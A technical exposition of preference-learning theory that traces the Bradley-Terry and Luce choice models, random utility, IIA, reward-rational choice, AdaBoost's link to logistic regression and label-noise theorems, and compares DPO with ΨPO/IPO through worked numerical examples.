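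The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on a different problem, ranking chess players who had not all played each other. In 1929 he gave each player a positive strength w and set the probability that a beats b to w_a/(w_a + w_b). The strengths have no finite estimates if the players can be split into two groups where nobody in one ever loses to anybody in the other. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who did not know of Zermelo's work, published the same formula for experiments such as taste tests. Writing w as exp(r) puts the formula in the form that DPO uses.

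In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choices from sets of any size. Take a large set of options and a smaller set inside it. Luce's choice axiom requires that the probability of choosing a from the large set equals the probability that the choice falls somewhere in the smaller set, times the probability of choosing a when only the smaller set is on offer. Luce proved that this holds exactly when every option has a positive weight w and

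P(a from S) = w_a / Σ w_j, with the sum over all options j in the set S

For two options this is Bradley-Terry. Nothing in the axiom refers to random impressions, so Luce's theory and Thurstone's look unrelated.

### Random utility

Random utility links Thurstone's and Luce's models. Block and Marschak set out this framework in 1960, and the economist Daniel McFadden turned it into a practical method in 1974. Each option i has a utility v_i + e_i, where v_i is fixed and e_i is random, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Thurstone's Case V is the version with normally distributed e_i. Luce's rule follows if the e_i are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability is exp(−exp(−x)) and whose right tail is longer than its left.

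In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) credits this result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof. A Gumbel variable is −log Y, where Y is a waiting time with a constant hazard, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. The option with the largest v_i − log Y_i is therefore the one with the smallest Y_i/exp(v_i). Dividing a waiting time by exp(v_i) multiplies the event's rate by exp(v_i). The chosen option is the one whose event happens first, and the probability of this is proportional to the event's rate, which is Luce's rule with w_i = exp(v_i).

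The random term e_i has two readings, and Bradley-Terry is compatible with both. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists took the individual's choice to be random, whereas McFadden took it to be fully determined, with e_i standing for whatever the analyst does not know about the person and the options. The formula is the same, but in McFadden's version a 70% vote share for A means that 70% of people prefer A, not that each person prefers A 70% of the time.

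McFadden's team tested the method on a new train line, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), by surveying commuters around San Francisco before it opened and interviewing them again in 1975 (McFadden 2002, *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*). The model forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, and the actual share was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%. But McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and they forecast a bus share of 14.9% when the true figure was 12.2%. An accurate forecast of the total is therefore weak evidence that the model describes individual choices correctly.

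### Why pairs do not settle the noise law

For pairwise data, Bradley-Terry requires only that the difference between the two options' random terms follow the logistic curve, because the choice depends on the random terms only through that difference. Gumbel noise gives a logistic difference, but so does Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, which has its long tail on the left. Yellott also cites another such distribution, found by Laha, which has a very long formula and is implausible as a theory of behaviour. Someone can therefore use Bradley-Terry on pairwise data without assuming Gumbel noise.

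Choices among three options can distinguish noise models that make the same predictions for every pair. Suppose A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. Under both Gumbel noise and reversed Gumbel noise, A beats B two times in three and beats C four times in five, but the two models make different predictions when a person picks the best of all three.

| Noise | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel (Luce's rule) | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
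| Reversed Gumbel | 61.0% | 28.6% | 10.5% |

Yellott proved that if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel noise yields Luce's rule for sets of three or more options. The result depends on independence because adding the same random draw to every option's utility changes the distribution of the utilities but never changes which is highest, so no choice data could detect it. In a later note, Yellott found two different noise distributions that give the same probabilities even for choices among three options, contrary to his 1977 conjecture, but the result about Gumbel noise still stands.

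Because Gumbel noise is asymmetric, a ranking that a rater builds from the top down needn't have the same probability as one built from the bottom up. If the person in the example names the worst of the three options by picking the lowest utility, C is named worst 61% of the time, whereas Luce's rule with reciprocal weights would give 57%. Luce showed in 1959 that no model of this type satisfies the choice axiom for both best and worst choices, unless all options are equally likely.

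Pairwise data carry some information about the noise, because different noise distributions predict different results for a third pair. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A should then beat C 94.1% of the time under Bradley-Terry, 95.4% under Thurstone's normal noise, and 92% under exponential noise. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take over a thousand labels on the third pair to tell Bradley-Terry from Thurstone. A population that followed Thurstone's model perfectly would also give a slightly negative cycle sum, so a nonzero sum doesn't prove that raters lack stable scores.

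In fact, Bradley-Terry can hold when nobody is choosing at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which one source writes every winning response and another source independently writes every losing one. Let p₊(y) and p₋(y) be the probabilities that the two sources produce the text y. Given two texts a and b, the odds that a was the winner are

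p₊(a)·p₋(b) / [p₊(b)·p₋(a)]

When each pair contains one response drawn from a source p₊ and one from a source p₋, and the response from p₊ always wins, the preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model in which text y has the score log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Olmo 3's pairs, in which the larger Qwen3 model's response always wins, come close to this design. No finite score for each model fits them, but a finite score for each text can, because either model could in principle have written either text. The fitted reward then measures how much more typical a text is of the larger model than of the smaller one. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any Bradley-Terry preferences could have come from such a pair of sources, so a good fit is not evidence that anyone compared the responses by quality.

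### The red bus and the blue bus

Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing a over b are w_a/w_b, whatever else is on offer. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), lets an analyst estimate the odds between two options using only the people who chose one of them. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and his objection is now best known as a story about buses.

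A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Since the commuter has no preference between the buses, all three options have equal weight, and Luce's rule lowers the probability of driving from one half to one third. A more plausible result is one half for the car and one quarter for each bus.

The error arises because the random terms are independent. Each bus gets its own draw, so the buses have two chances to beat the car. The larger of two independent Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw plus ln 2, so a second bus doubles the odds of taking a bus. Luce's rule does give reasonable results when every option is duplicated equally. In Yellott's example, replacing one coffee, one tea and one milk with k identical cups of each adds ln k to the utility of every drink, so the proportions choosing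 each drink don't change. Yellott proved that among models with independent and identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel model has this property for every k.

Economists kept the logit formula, as they call Luce's rule with exponential weights, and relaxed the independence. In a nested logit model, the analyst groups similar options and gives each group the weight

(Σ exp(v_j/λ))^λ

where the sum is over the group's members and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how independent their random terms are. Groups compete by weight, and members then share their group's probability in proportion to exp(v_j/λ). If the car and both buses have v = 0, the car's weight is 1 and the buses' joint weight is 2^λ. At λ = 1 the car's share is one third, as in Luce's rule. At λ = 0.5 it is 41%, and as λ approaches 0 it approaches one half. The analyst must know which options belong together, however.

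A mixed logit model instead averages over groups of people who each obey Luce's rule. Suppose half of commuters prefer the car to a bus by 99 to 1 and the other half prefer a bus by 99 to 1. After the blue bus arrives, the first half drives 98% of the time and the second half 0.5%, so the overall share of driving is 49%. IIA holds for each commuter but fails for the population. McFadden and Train showed that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes, so a good fit reveals little about how individuals choose. Hausman and McFadden's direct test of IIA estimates the model on the full set of options and again on a subset. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the two estimates should not differ systematically if IIA holds.

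DPO's data can't be used for this test, because each choice set has two options and nobody adds a third. A Bradley-Terry model would also fit the pairwise choices in the bus example perfectly, since all three pairs split evenly and equal scores reproduce that. The error appears only when someone uses the scores to predict a choice among all three options.

The optimal RLHF policy also has the form of Luce's rule, with weights π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose a model can say yes in one wording or no in two, and all three responses have equal reward and equal reference probability. The optimal policy then says no two times in three. This preference for no comes from the KL penalty, not from any assumption about raters. The extra wording causes no distortion if the reference policy already gives each wording of no half as much probability as the wording of yes.

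### Reward-rational choice

Raters do more than compare pairs. They also write example answers, edit bad ones, press a thumbs-down button or switch a machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put such feedback into one formula, which they developed for robots. A person gives feedback c by choosing it from a set C of possible feedback, with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(k · E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(k · E[r(ξ′)])

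A trajectory ξ is everything the robot does from start to finish, and the sum in the denominator is over every option in C. Each average E is over the trajectories that an option stands for, and the grounding is the rule that links options to trajectories. The number k measures how rational the person is. At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and as k grows they choose the option with the highest reward more reliably. Jeon and colleagues call this number β, but it is different from the β that sets the KL penalty.

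| Feedback | Options the person had | What the feedback stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
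| Instruction in words | Every instruction in the domain | Any trajectory consistent with the words |
| Reward or punishment | Plus one or minus one | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The last row shows why the grounding matters. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished relative to what they expected. A punishment then means that the robot did worse than expected, not necessarily that its performance deserves a low score, because a usually excellent robot can be punished for a performance that is only good. The set of options matters for instructions. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so.

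This unification is looser than the link between Luce's choice rule and Gumbel noise, because Jeon and colleagues had to alter some earlier methods slightly to make them fit. In one of these methods, a robot learns from the state in which people left a room. The original version added up probabilities outside the exponential, while the new one averages rewards inside it, so the two are not equivalent. The framework does provide a list of what an analyst must specify before feedback can count as evidence about reward.

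When a rater compares two responses, Bradley-Terry assumes that the only options are the two responses shown, that the rater judges the whole text of each rather than an impression of its first paragraph, and that k, the factor multiplying the reward r, is the same for every rater and every pair. Using a single k is harmless in itself, because a larger k with a proportionally smaller reward gives the same product k · r and therefore the same probabilities. But the relative sizes of k matter when developers combine several kinds of feedback. If they give demonstrations twice the k of comparisons, the same difference in reward has twice the effect on the log-odds of a demonstration as on those of a comparison, and they cannot check this ratio using comparison data alone.

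The formula can also be derived without assuming Gumbel noise. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person's choices are, on average, within some fixed amount of the best possible reward, then take the distribution with the greatest entropy, which assumes as little else as possible. This supports the formula as a default when an analyst knows nothing more about the person, but analysts often know more about real raters.

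### When the assumed options are wrong

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce a study of what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had.

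A simulated person demonstrated a path across a grid with patches of lava, always picking the best path from a randomly chosen set. A simulated robot then inferred the reward from the demonstration while assuming a different random set. Regret is how much less reward this robot earned than one that assumed the correct set. Each row of the table averages 24 runs.

| Robot's assumed set | Was the best path available to the person? | Mean regret |
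| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same path from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the average regret is zero when each mistake is as likely as its mirror image. This result doesn't apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction.

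The last row is the dangerous case. Suppose the person has only two bad paths available and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's assumed set contains that path and otherwise only shorter, safer ones, the robot concludes that the person wants lava and delay, the opposite of the truth. Such cases are rare but severe. The worst regret was 24.7, and the mean of 2.06 has a standard error of about 1.3, so the mean depends on a few runs. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are a poor model of human oversight. In one more realistic run, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67. They suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the worst case less likely.

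Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the interface fixes the options. It returns when developers train a model to imitate the winning responses as if they were demonstrations. A rater who marks the less poor of two poor answers has reported only that it is better than the other. Imitation treats that answer as the rater's choice from everything the model could have written, which is the fourth row of the table. DPO's loss avoids this mistake by using the label as a comparison.

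### When rationality varies

A constant k implies that a given gap in score is equally easy to detect in every pair, which is doubtful. Suppose A is a good answer, B is the same answer with a typo, and C is a quite different answer of similar quality. Nearly everyone prefers A to B, because the typo is the only difference. People split almost evenly between C and either of the others, because they weigh the differences in content differently. The table shows made-up vote shares with this pattern and the Bradley-Terry model that fits them best when raters see all three pairs equally often.

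| Pair | Actual share for the first | Bradley-Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 99% | 83% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 51% | 35% |

The fit understates the preference for A over B and reverses the preference between B and C. This can happen without flipped labels or disagreement about typing errors. Minimizing the loss finds the single set of scores with the least average error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this error is the KL divergence between actual and fitted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In this example, the clear preference for A over B lowers B's score enough to put it below C.

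Economists have found many choices with this pattern. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes them as failures of strong transitivity, the rule that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of the two majorities. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's Case V and every other model that uses a fixed curve to turn score differences into probabilities satisfy that rule. The actual shares in the table violate it, since A beats C by much less than it beats B. The shares do satisfy a weaker rule, moderate transitivity, which requires only that a beat c by at least the smaller of the two majorities. In the paper's model, the probability of choosing a over b depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance that measures how unlike the options are. In effect, each pair has its own k, which is large when the options are similar. He and Natenzon report that this model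 still restricts the data enough to predict choices well out of sample. Applying it to language models would require a measure of distance between responses, which preference labels alone do not provide.

Bradley-Terry can also fail when raters differ, because it treats all disagreement as noise. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that hands people objects. Right-handed and left-handed people want the object on different sides, and if nobody records which hand a person uses, their combined choices look like noise even though each person is perfectly consistent. The paper's method therefore learns a set of reward functions or policies, so that each group can have one that suits it. The main theorem says that the set the method searches for contains the best policy for each group, but it holds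 only if raters never make mistakes, so that none of their disagreement is noise.

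## Boosting explained as logistic regression, and the dispute that followed

Boosting, like least squares, was widely used before anyone connected it to a probability model. Around 1990, computer scientists asked whether many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than a coin flip, could be combined into an accurate one. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, did this very well. In 2000, three statisticians showed that it minimises a loss closely related to logistic regression. Their result revealed how AdaBoost treats mislabelled examples, but researchers later disagreed about what followed from it.

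### How AdaBoost works

Each training example x has a label y of +1 or −1 (spam or not spam, for example). A weak classifier f(x) also outputs +1 or −1. It is often a stump, a decision tree with a single yes-or-no test.

1. Give every example the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Find the weak classifier with the smallest weighted error, err, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
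3. Give this classifier a vote of c = ½ · ln((1 − err)/err).
4. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by exp(c) and of each example it got right by exp(−c). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Return to step 2, and continue for hundreds of rounds.

The final classifier adds up the votes, F(x) = Σ c · f(x), and answers with the sign of F.

Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then err is 0.3 and the vote is 0.42. The three misclassified examples each rise in weight from 0.1 to 0.167, and the other seven each fall to 0.071. Each group now holds half the total weight, so the first classifier does no better than chance on the reweighted data, and the next one has to learn something different. An example that successive classifiers get wrong keeps gaining weight, whether it is hard or mislabelled.

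### The loss behind the algorithm

*Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) showed that these steps reduce the average of the exponential loss, exp(−yF(x)). The margin, yF(x), is positive when F(x) has the same sign as the label y, and it plays the same role as the margin in DPO.

Adding a new term c · f to F multiplies each example's loss, exp(−yF), by exp(−c · y · f). The old loss therefore acts as a weight on the example, and it is the weight that AdaBoost uses. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the new loss is

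(1 − err) · exp(−c) + err · exp(c)

For any positive c, this is smallest when err is smallest, which gives step 2. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the vote in step 3. AdaBoost never revises earlier votes, so it approaches the minimum one term at a time.

Now suppose that a share p of all examples with the same x have the label +1. Their average loss is p · exp(−F) + (1 − p) · exp(F), which is lowest at

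F = ½ · ln(p/(1 − p))

This is half the log-odds. The same F minimizes the logistic regression loss on this scale, ln(1 + exp(−2yF)). If 80% of the labels are +1, both losses give F = 0.69, which converts back to a probability of 80%. With unlimited data and no restriction on F, the two losses give the same result.

The losses differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. In the table, pull is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin rises, which measures how strongly an example affects the fit.

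| Margin | Model's probability for the recorded label | Exponential loss | Logistic loss | Exponential pull | Logistic pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 12% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| −3 | 0.25% | 20.1 | 6.0 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 0.005% | 148.4 | 10.0 | 148.4 | 2.0 |

Under exponential loss, one example at a margin of −5 has as much pull as 148 examples on which the model is undecided. Under logistic loss it has as much as two. This is useful if the label is right and harmful if it is a mistake, so AdaBoost in effect assumes that labels are almost never wrong. Friedman and colleagues also point out that exponential loss is not the negative log-likelihood of any probability model for the labels. They proposed LogitBoost, which minimises the logistic loss instead. (Exponential loss is also one of the convex functions Ψ that can serve as a preference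 loss.)

Lebanon and Lafferty (2001), in *Boosting and Maximum Likelihood for Exponential Models*, showed that AdaBoost and maximum likelihood differ by a single constraint. In their formulation, both methods assign a non-negative number to each possible label of each example. Both choose the numbers closest to a default, measured by an extended KL divergence, that satisfy the same conditions on the weak classifiers' outputs. Maximum likelihood also requires each example's numbers to add up to 1, as probabilities must.

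With two classes, AdaBoost assigns 1 to the recorded label and exp(−yF) to the other, where F is the full log-odds, not half. At a margin of yF = −5, the other label gets 148. Dividing both numbers by their sum turns them into probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. The number on the other label is also the example's weight in training, so normalising changes that weight from exp(−yF) to σ(−yF), the bounded weight in DPO's gradient. AdaBoost's sensitivity to bad labels thus comes from not requiring the numbers to sum to 1, as any probability model would. Lebanon and Lafferty add that AdaBoost and logistic regression produce the same classifier once there are enough features to fit the training data, so the missing requirement matters most when the model is too limited to fit them.

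### Experiments against the statistical view

Statisticians drew practical advice from the new interpretation. In a 2001 textbook, the same three authors described LogitBoost's loss as "far more robust in noisy settings". Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested this and other advice on simulated data. In their main simulation, each example had 20 inputs, five of which determined the correct label, and a random 10% of labels were wrong. They trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds and repeated the experiment 100 times.

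| Advice | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Use stumps if the true rule adds up separate effects of the inputs | Trees with eight leaves had a lower error than stumps in 96 of 100 runs |
| Use LogitBoost if labels are noisy | AdaBoost had a lower error in 96 of 100 runs |
| Stop early to avoid fitting noise | On pure noise with 20% of labels in the minority class, the error after 1,000 rounds was 20.0%, the lowest possible |
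| Convert F into a probability | After ten rounds nearly all estimates were below 1% or above 99%, while every true probability was 10% or 90% |

When Mease and Wyner removed the wrong labels from the main simulation, stumps did better than the larger trees in 81 of 100 runs. One would expect the reverse if larger trees were more prone to fitting noise.

The journal published several replies. Kristin Bennett reran the comparison with LogitBoost on a second simulation from the paper and found a numerical fault. After about 375 rounds, the loss was so small that LogitBoost's fixed step overshot, and the test error rose. Until then, LogitBoost was competitive with AdaBoost, so the comparison is weak evidence against logistic loss. Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle sided with Mease and Wyner. They argued that boosting large trees works mainly by averaging out the trees' random variation, which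 theories about limiting a model's complexity do not account for. Bickel and Ritov (2008) subtitled their reply, *Response to Mease and Wyner*, "And Yet It Overfits".

Bennett's explanation does not affect the result about probabilities, which bears most directly on the unification. F equals half the log-odds when it minimizes the average loss over unlimited data. With 200 examples, each labelled once, the trees can fit every label, and the loss then keeps falling as the size of F grows. The sign of F can still predict the correct class well, even though its size gives almost no information about probability. Friedman and colleagues had correctly identified the loss, but the practical advice also assumed that using a simpler model to get closer to the minimum would produce a better classifier.

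### A dataset that defeats every convex booster

Long and Servedio (2008) proved in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* that replacing exponential loss with a gentler convex loss does not solve the problem of noisy labels. Their theorem covers every loss φ(margin) that is smooth, convex and never increasing, slopes downward at zero, and approaches zero at large margins. Exponential and logistic loss both qualify. The booster looks for the weighted sum of a fixed set of base classifiers with the lowest average loss. For any such φ, and any flip rate above zero and below one half, there is a set of four examples that some weighted sum classifies perfectly, but the booster gets two of them wrong when labels are flipped at that rate.

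The construction uses two base classifiers, which return an example's coordinates x₁ and x₂ as graded votes. It has four examples, all with the true label +1. Long and Servedio call the one at (1, 0) the large-margin example, the two at (γ, −γ) the penalizers and the one at (γ, 5γ) the puller, where γ is a small number. x₁ alone classifies all four correctly.

The table compares the best classifier that uses only x₁ with the best one that uses both coordinates, for the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−margin)), γ = 0.02 and a flip rate of 10%.

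| Example | Position | Score using x₁ only | Score at the minimum | Fitted probability of +1 at the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 2.49 | 2.45 | 92% |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.05 | −0.14 | 47% |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Average loss | | 0.587 | 0.561 | |

The correct probability is 90% for every example, which corresponds to a score of ln 9, or 2.20. To give the penalizers that score using x₁ alone, its weight would have to be 110. But one in ten copies of the large-margin example is labeled −1, and those copies would have a margin of −110. A convex loss that slopes downward at zero grows at least in proportion to the size of an error, so their loss would be very large. The flipped copies therefore keep the weight on x₁ to about 2.5, which leaves the scores of the other three examples close to zero. Only x₂ can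 raise any of those scores much further. Extra weight on x₂ raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, so the loss is lowest when x₂ has a weight of 9.3, which misclassifies both penalizers.

In the journal version, Long and Servedio (2010) showed that two common safeguards do not help. With the four points suitably rotated, the booster reaches the bad solution in its first round, so stopping early does not prevent it. A limit fixed in advance on the total size of the votes fails on another dataset.

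They also ran three boosters on 100 simulated datasets with 21 yes-or-no features and 10% of labels flipped. Before the flips, a majority vote of the features would have classified every example correctly. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only in proportion to the error. Losses that grow more slowly therefore helped, as Friedman and colleagues' analysis suggests, but not by much. The theorem concerns a worst-case dataset, constructed for a given loss and flip rate, and doesn't show that such data are common.

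### Whether to blame the loss or the model

Most readers summarised the theorem as saying that convex losses cannot cope with label noise. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), for example, cited the theorem before presenting experiments with BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex loss. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) was more careful, saying it was unclear whether robustness was a property of the loss, the algorithm or the combination of the two.

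Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blamed the linear model. Logistic loss is proper, so the prediction that minimizes it, out of all possible predictions, is the correct 90% for every example, which classifies all four correctly. A weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ cannot produce that prediction, because the only way it can give all four examples the same score is to give them all zero. The appendix of an earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), quotes dozens of papers that cite the theorem, and almost all of them leave out the restriction to weighted sums.

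To test this, Mansour and colleagues built a booster that works with several kinds of model and kept the losses convex. On Long and Servedio's data, linear models did no better than chance when γ was small. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training examples, reached the correct probabilities at every noise rate tried. A tree needs only one round because, even with no splits, it can predict 90% for every example.

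That may look too easy because every true label in the data is +1, but the conclusion also holds if we add a mirror image of each example, at (−x₁, −x₂) with the label −1. A constant classifier is then useless and the best linear classifier is the same as before, while a tree needs just one split, at x₁ = 0.

A richer model helps less on real data. In Long and Servedio's data, each input appears many times with both labels, so a flexible model can learn that 90% of the labels are positive. But when each input appears only once, a flexible model can memorise the flipped labels. In Mease and Wyner's main simulation, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 37.6%, compared with 24.6% for AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees.

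The same failure can occur in preference learning. Suppose a response's reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the positions in the table are the winner's features minus the loser's. Bradley-Terry has no intercept, so fitting the reward is the same calculation as above, and flipping 10% of the labels makes the reward model rank two of the four pairs wrongly. Uniform flips cannot reverse a majority if the policy class is unrestricted, but they do here. A limited policy class can make DPO fail even without flips.

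The linear model isn't solely to blame either, as Mansour and colleagues acknowledge. The correction rDPO also uses a convex loss, equal to the DPO loss minus e/(1 − 2e) times the margin, where e is the flip rate. With the right e, this loss matches the clean DPO loss on average, so the same linear reward ranks all four pairs correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to rDPO because its loss keeps falling at large margins instead of approaching zero.

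So changing either the model or the loss can repair this example, and the new loss can still be convex. Long and Servedio themselves explained in 2008 that an algorithm free to choose any function could keep the loss small on all its errors. The boosters that failed all used linear models as well as convex losses, but readers still blamed convexity, probably because they had learned from the statistical view to describe boosters by their losses. Frameworks for alignment losses can lead readers to the same mistake when they vary the loss but keep the policy class fixed.

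## ΨPO and GPO: how the shape of the loss sets the pull toward the reference policy

DPO's derivation suggests that β controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy. ΨPO and GPO, two frameworks from researchers at Google DeepMind, show that the shape of the loss also affects this distance, and that on much real data β controls it less than the derivation implies.

### Preference probabilities in place of a reward

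Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, drop the hidden reward and write the goal of training in terms of preference probabilities. In their framework, ΨPO, the best policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a response from the policy and y′ is a rival from the comparison distribution μ, which describes how often each response comes up for comparison. Ψ is any function that never decreases. (In Raheja and Pochhi's general loss, the same letter stands for a function of the margin.) The optimum has the same form as in RLHF,

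π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β)

except that g(y), the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over the rivals, takes the place of the reward.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If Bradley-Terry holds, the log-odds of y over y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over rivals y′ drawn from μ gives r(y) minus a term that is the same for every y, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The optimum is therefore the same as for RLHF and DPO, and it doesn't depend on μ.

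The log-odds scale is an unstated assumption that DPO inherits from Bradley-Terry. On this scale, raising a preference from 50% to 90% adds 2.20, and raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Few people would say that the second improvement matters more. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose the simplest alternative, Ψ(q) = q, which they call identity preference optimization (IPO). With this choice, g(y) is the response's average win rate against competing responses.

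### When one response always wins

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and raters always prefer A. Suppose also that the reference policy and the comparison distribution are both uniform. The log-odds of raters preferring A to B are infinite, so DPO's optimal policy always answers A, however large β is.

IPO compares A with itself half the time, which counts as a tie, and with B the other half. A's average win rate is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾, and B's is ¼. The optimal policy answers A with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1. The table shows how the two methods approach this case.

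| Raters who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| 99% | 99% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 51.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 62.2% | 66.6% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 51.2% |

At β = 10, DPO's policy answers A two-thirds of the time when 999 of 1,000 raters prefer A, but always when all 1,000 do. The KL penalty restrains DPO only if preferences are uncertain. DPO's derivation assumes finite rewards, which never produce a probability of 1, but its data usually look certain. With one rater per pair, the recorded preference is always 0 or 1. Even with three raters, if the true preference for A is 80%, all three choose A 51% of the time.

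Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that if each prompt has one pair of responses and one label, the policies that minimise DPO's loss do not depend on the reference policy at any β. IPO's optimum still moves between the reference policy and the best response as β changes. With more than two responses, DPO has this problem when the responses split into two groups and no response in one group ever loses to a response in the other, a condition Zermelo found for chess players.

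Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this on three responses, with one label for each pair (a over b, b over c and a over c). At every β they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always answers a. For IPO at β = 1, the formula gives probabilities of 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, because its reward model should also assign an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly, and that DPO loses this safeguard because it has no separate reward model. But DPO developers usually train for only a few passes over the data, and Hu and colleagues cite early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) as reasons why DPO models still resemble the reference. The number of training steps then partly controls how close the model stays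 to the reference, a role the derivation assigns to β.

IPO's restraint has a cost. For a single label, its loss is

(m − ½)²

where m is the margin, so it aims for a fixed margin of ½. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a pair can therefore reach zero loss while the policy still favours the wrong response. At β = 1 this happens if the reference makes the loser more than 1.65 times as likely as the winner, and at β = 0.1 if it makes it more than 148 times as likely. Ratios far above 148 are common when one response is much longer than the other.

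### How IPO depends on the comparisons

IPO does not need Bradley-Terry, but it has its own assumptions. The loss above replaces the theory's average win rates against all rivals with a label for one pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this substitution is valid if both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution μ. Pairs that compare a large model's response with a small model's do not meet this condition.

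Under IPO, adding a label that prefers a over c can reduce a's lead over c. Suppose the data contain two labels, a over b and b over c, with β = 1 and a uniform reference. IPO can give both pairs a margin of ½, which makes a 2.7 times as likely as c. Now add a third label, a over c. The three margins cannot all be ½, and the loss is lowest when a is only 1.9 times as likely as c.

Even when the draws are independent, IPO's target depends on μ. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer A to B, and that A and B both almost always beat a third response, C. If raters only see A and B, the two win rates differ by 0.25, and at β = 0.1 IPO makes A about 12 times as likely as B relative to the reference. If C makes up 90% of the draws, A and B both win nearly all their comparisons, so the difference falls to 0.025 and A is only 1.3 times as likely. Bradley-Terry can hold in both cases, and DPO then makes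 A 3 to the power 10, or about 59,000, times as likely as B relative to the reference in each.

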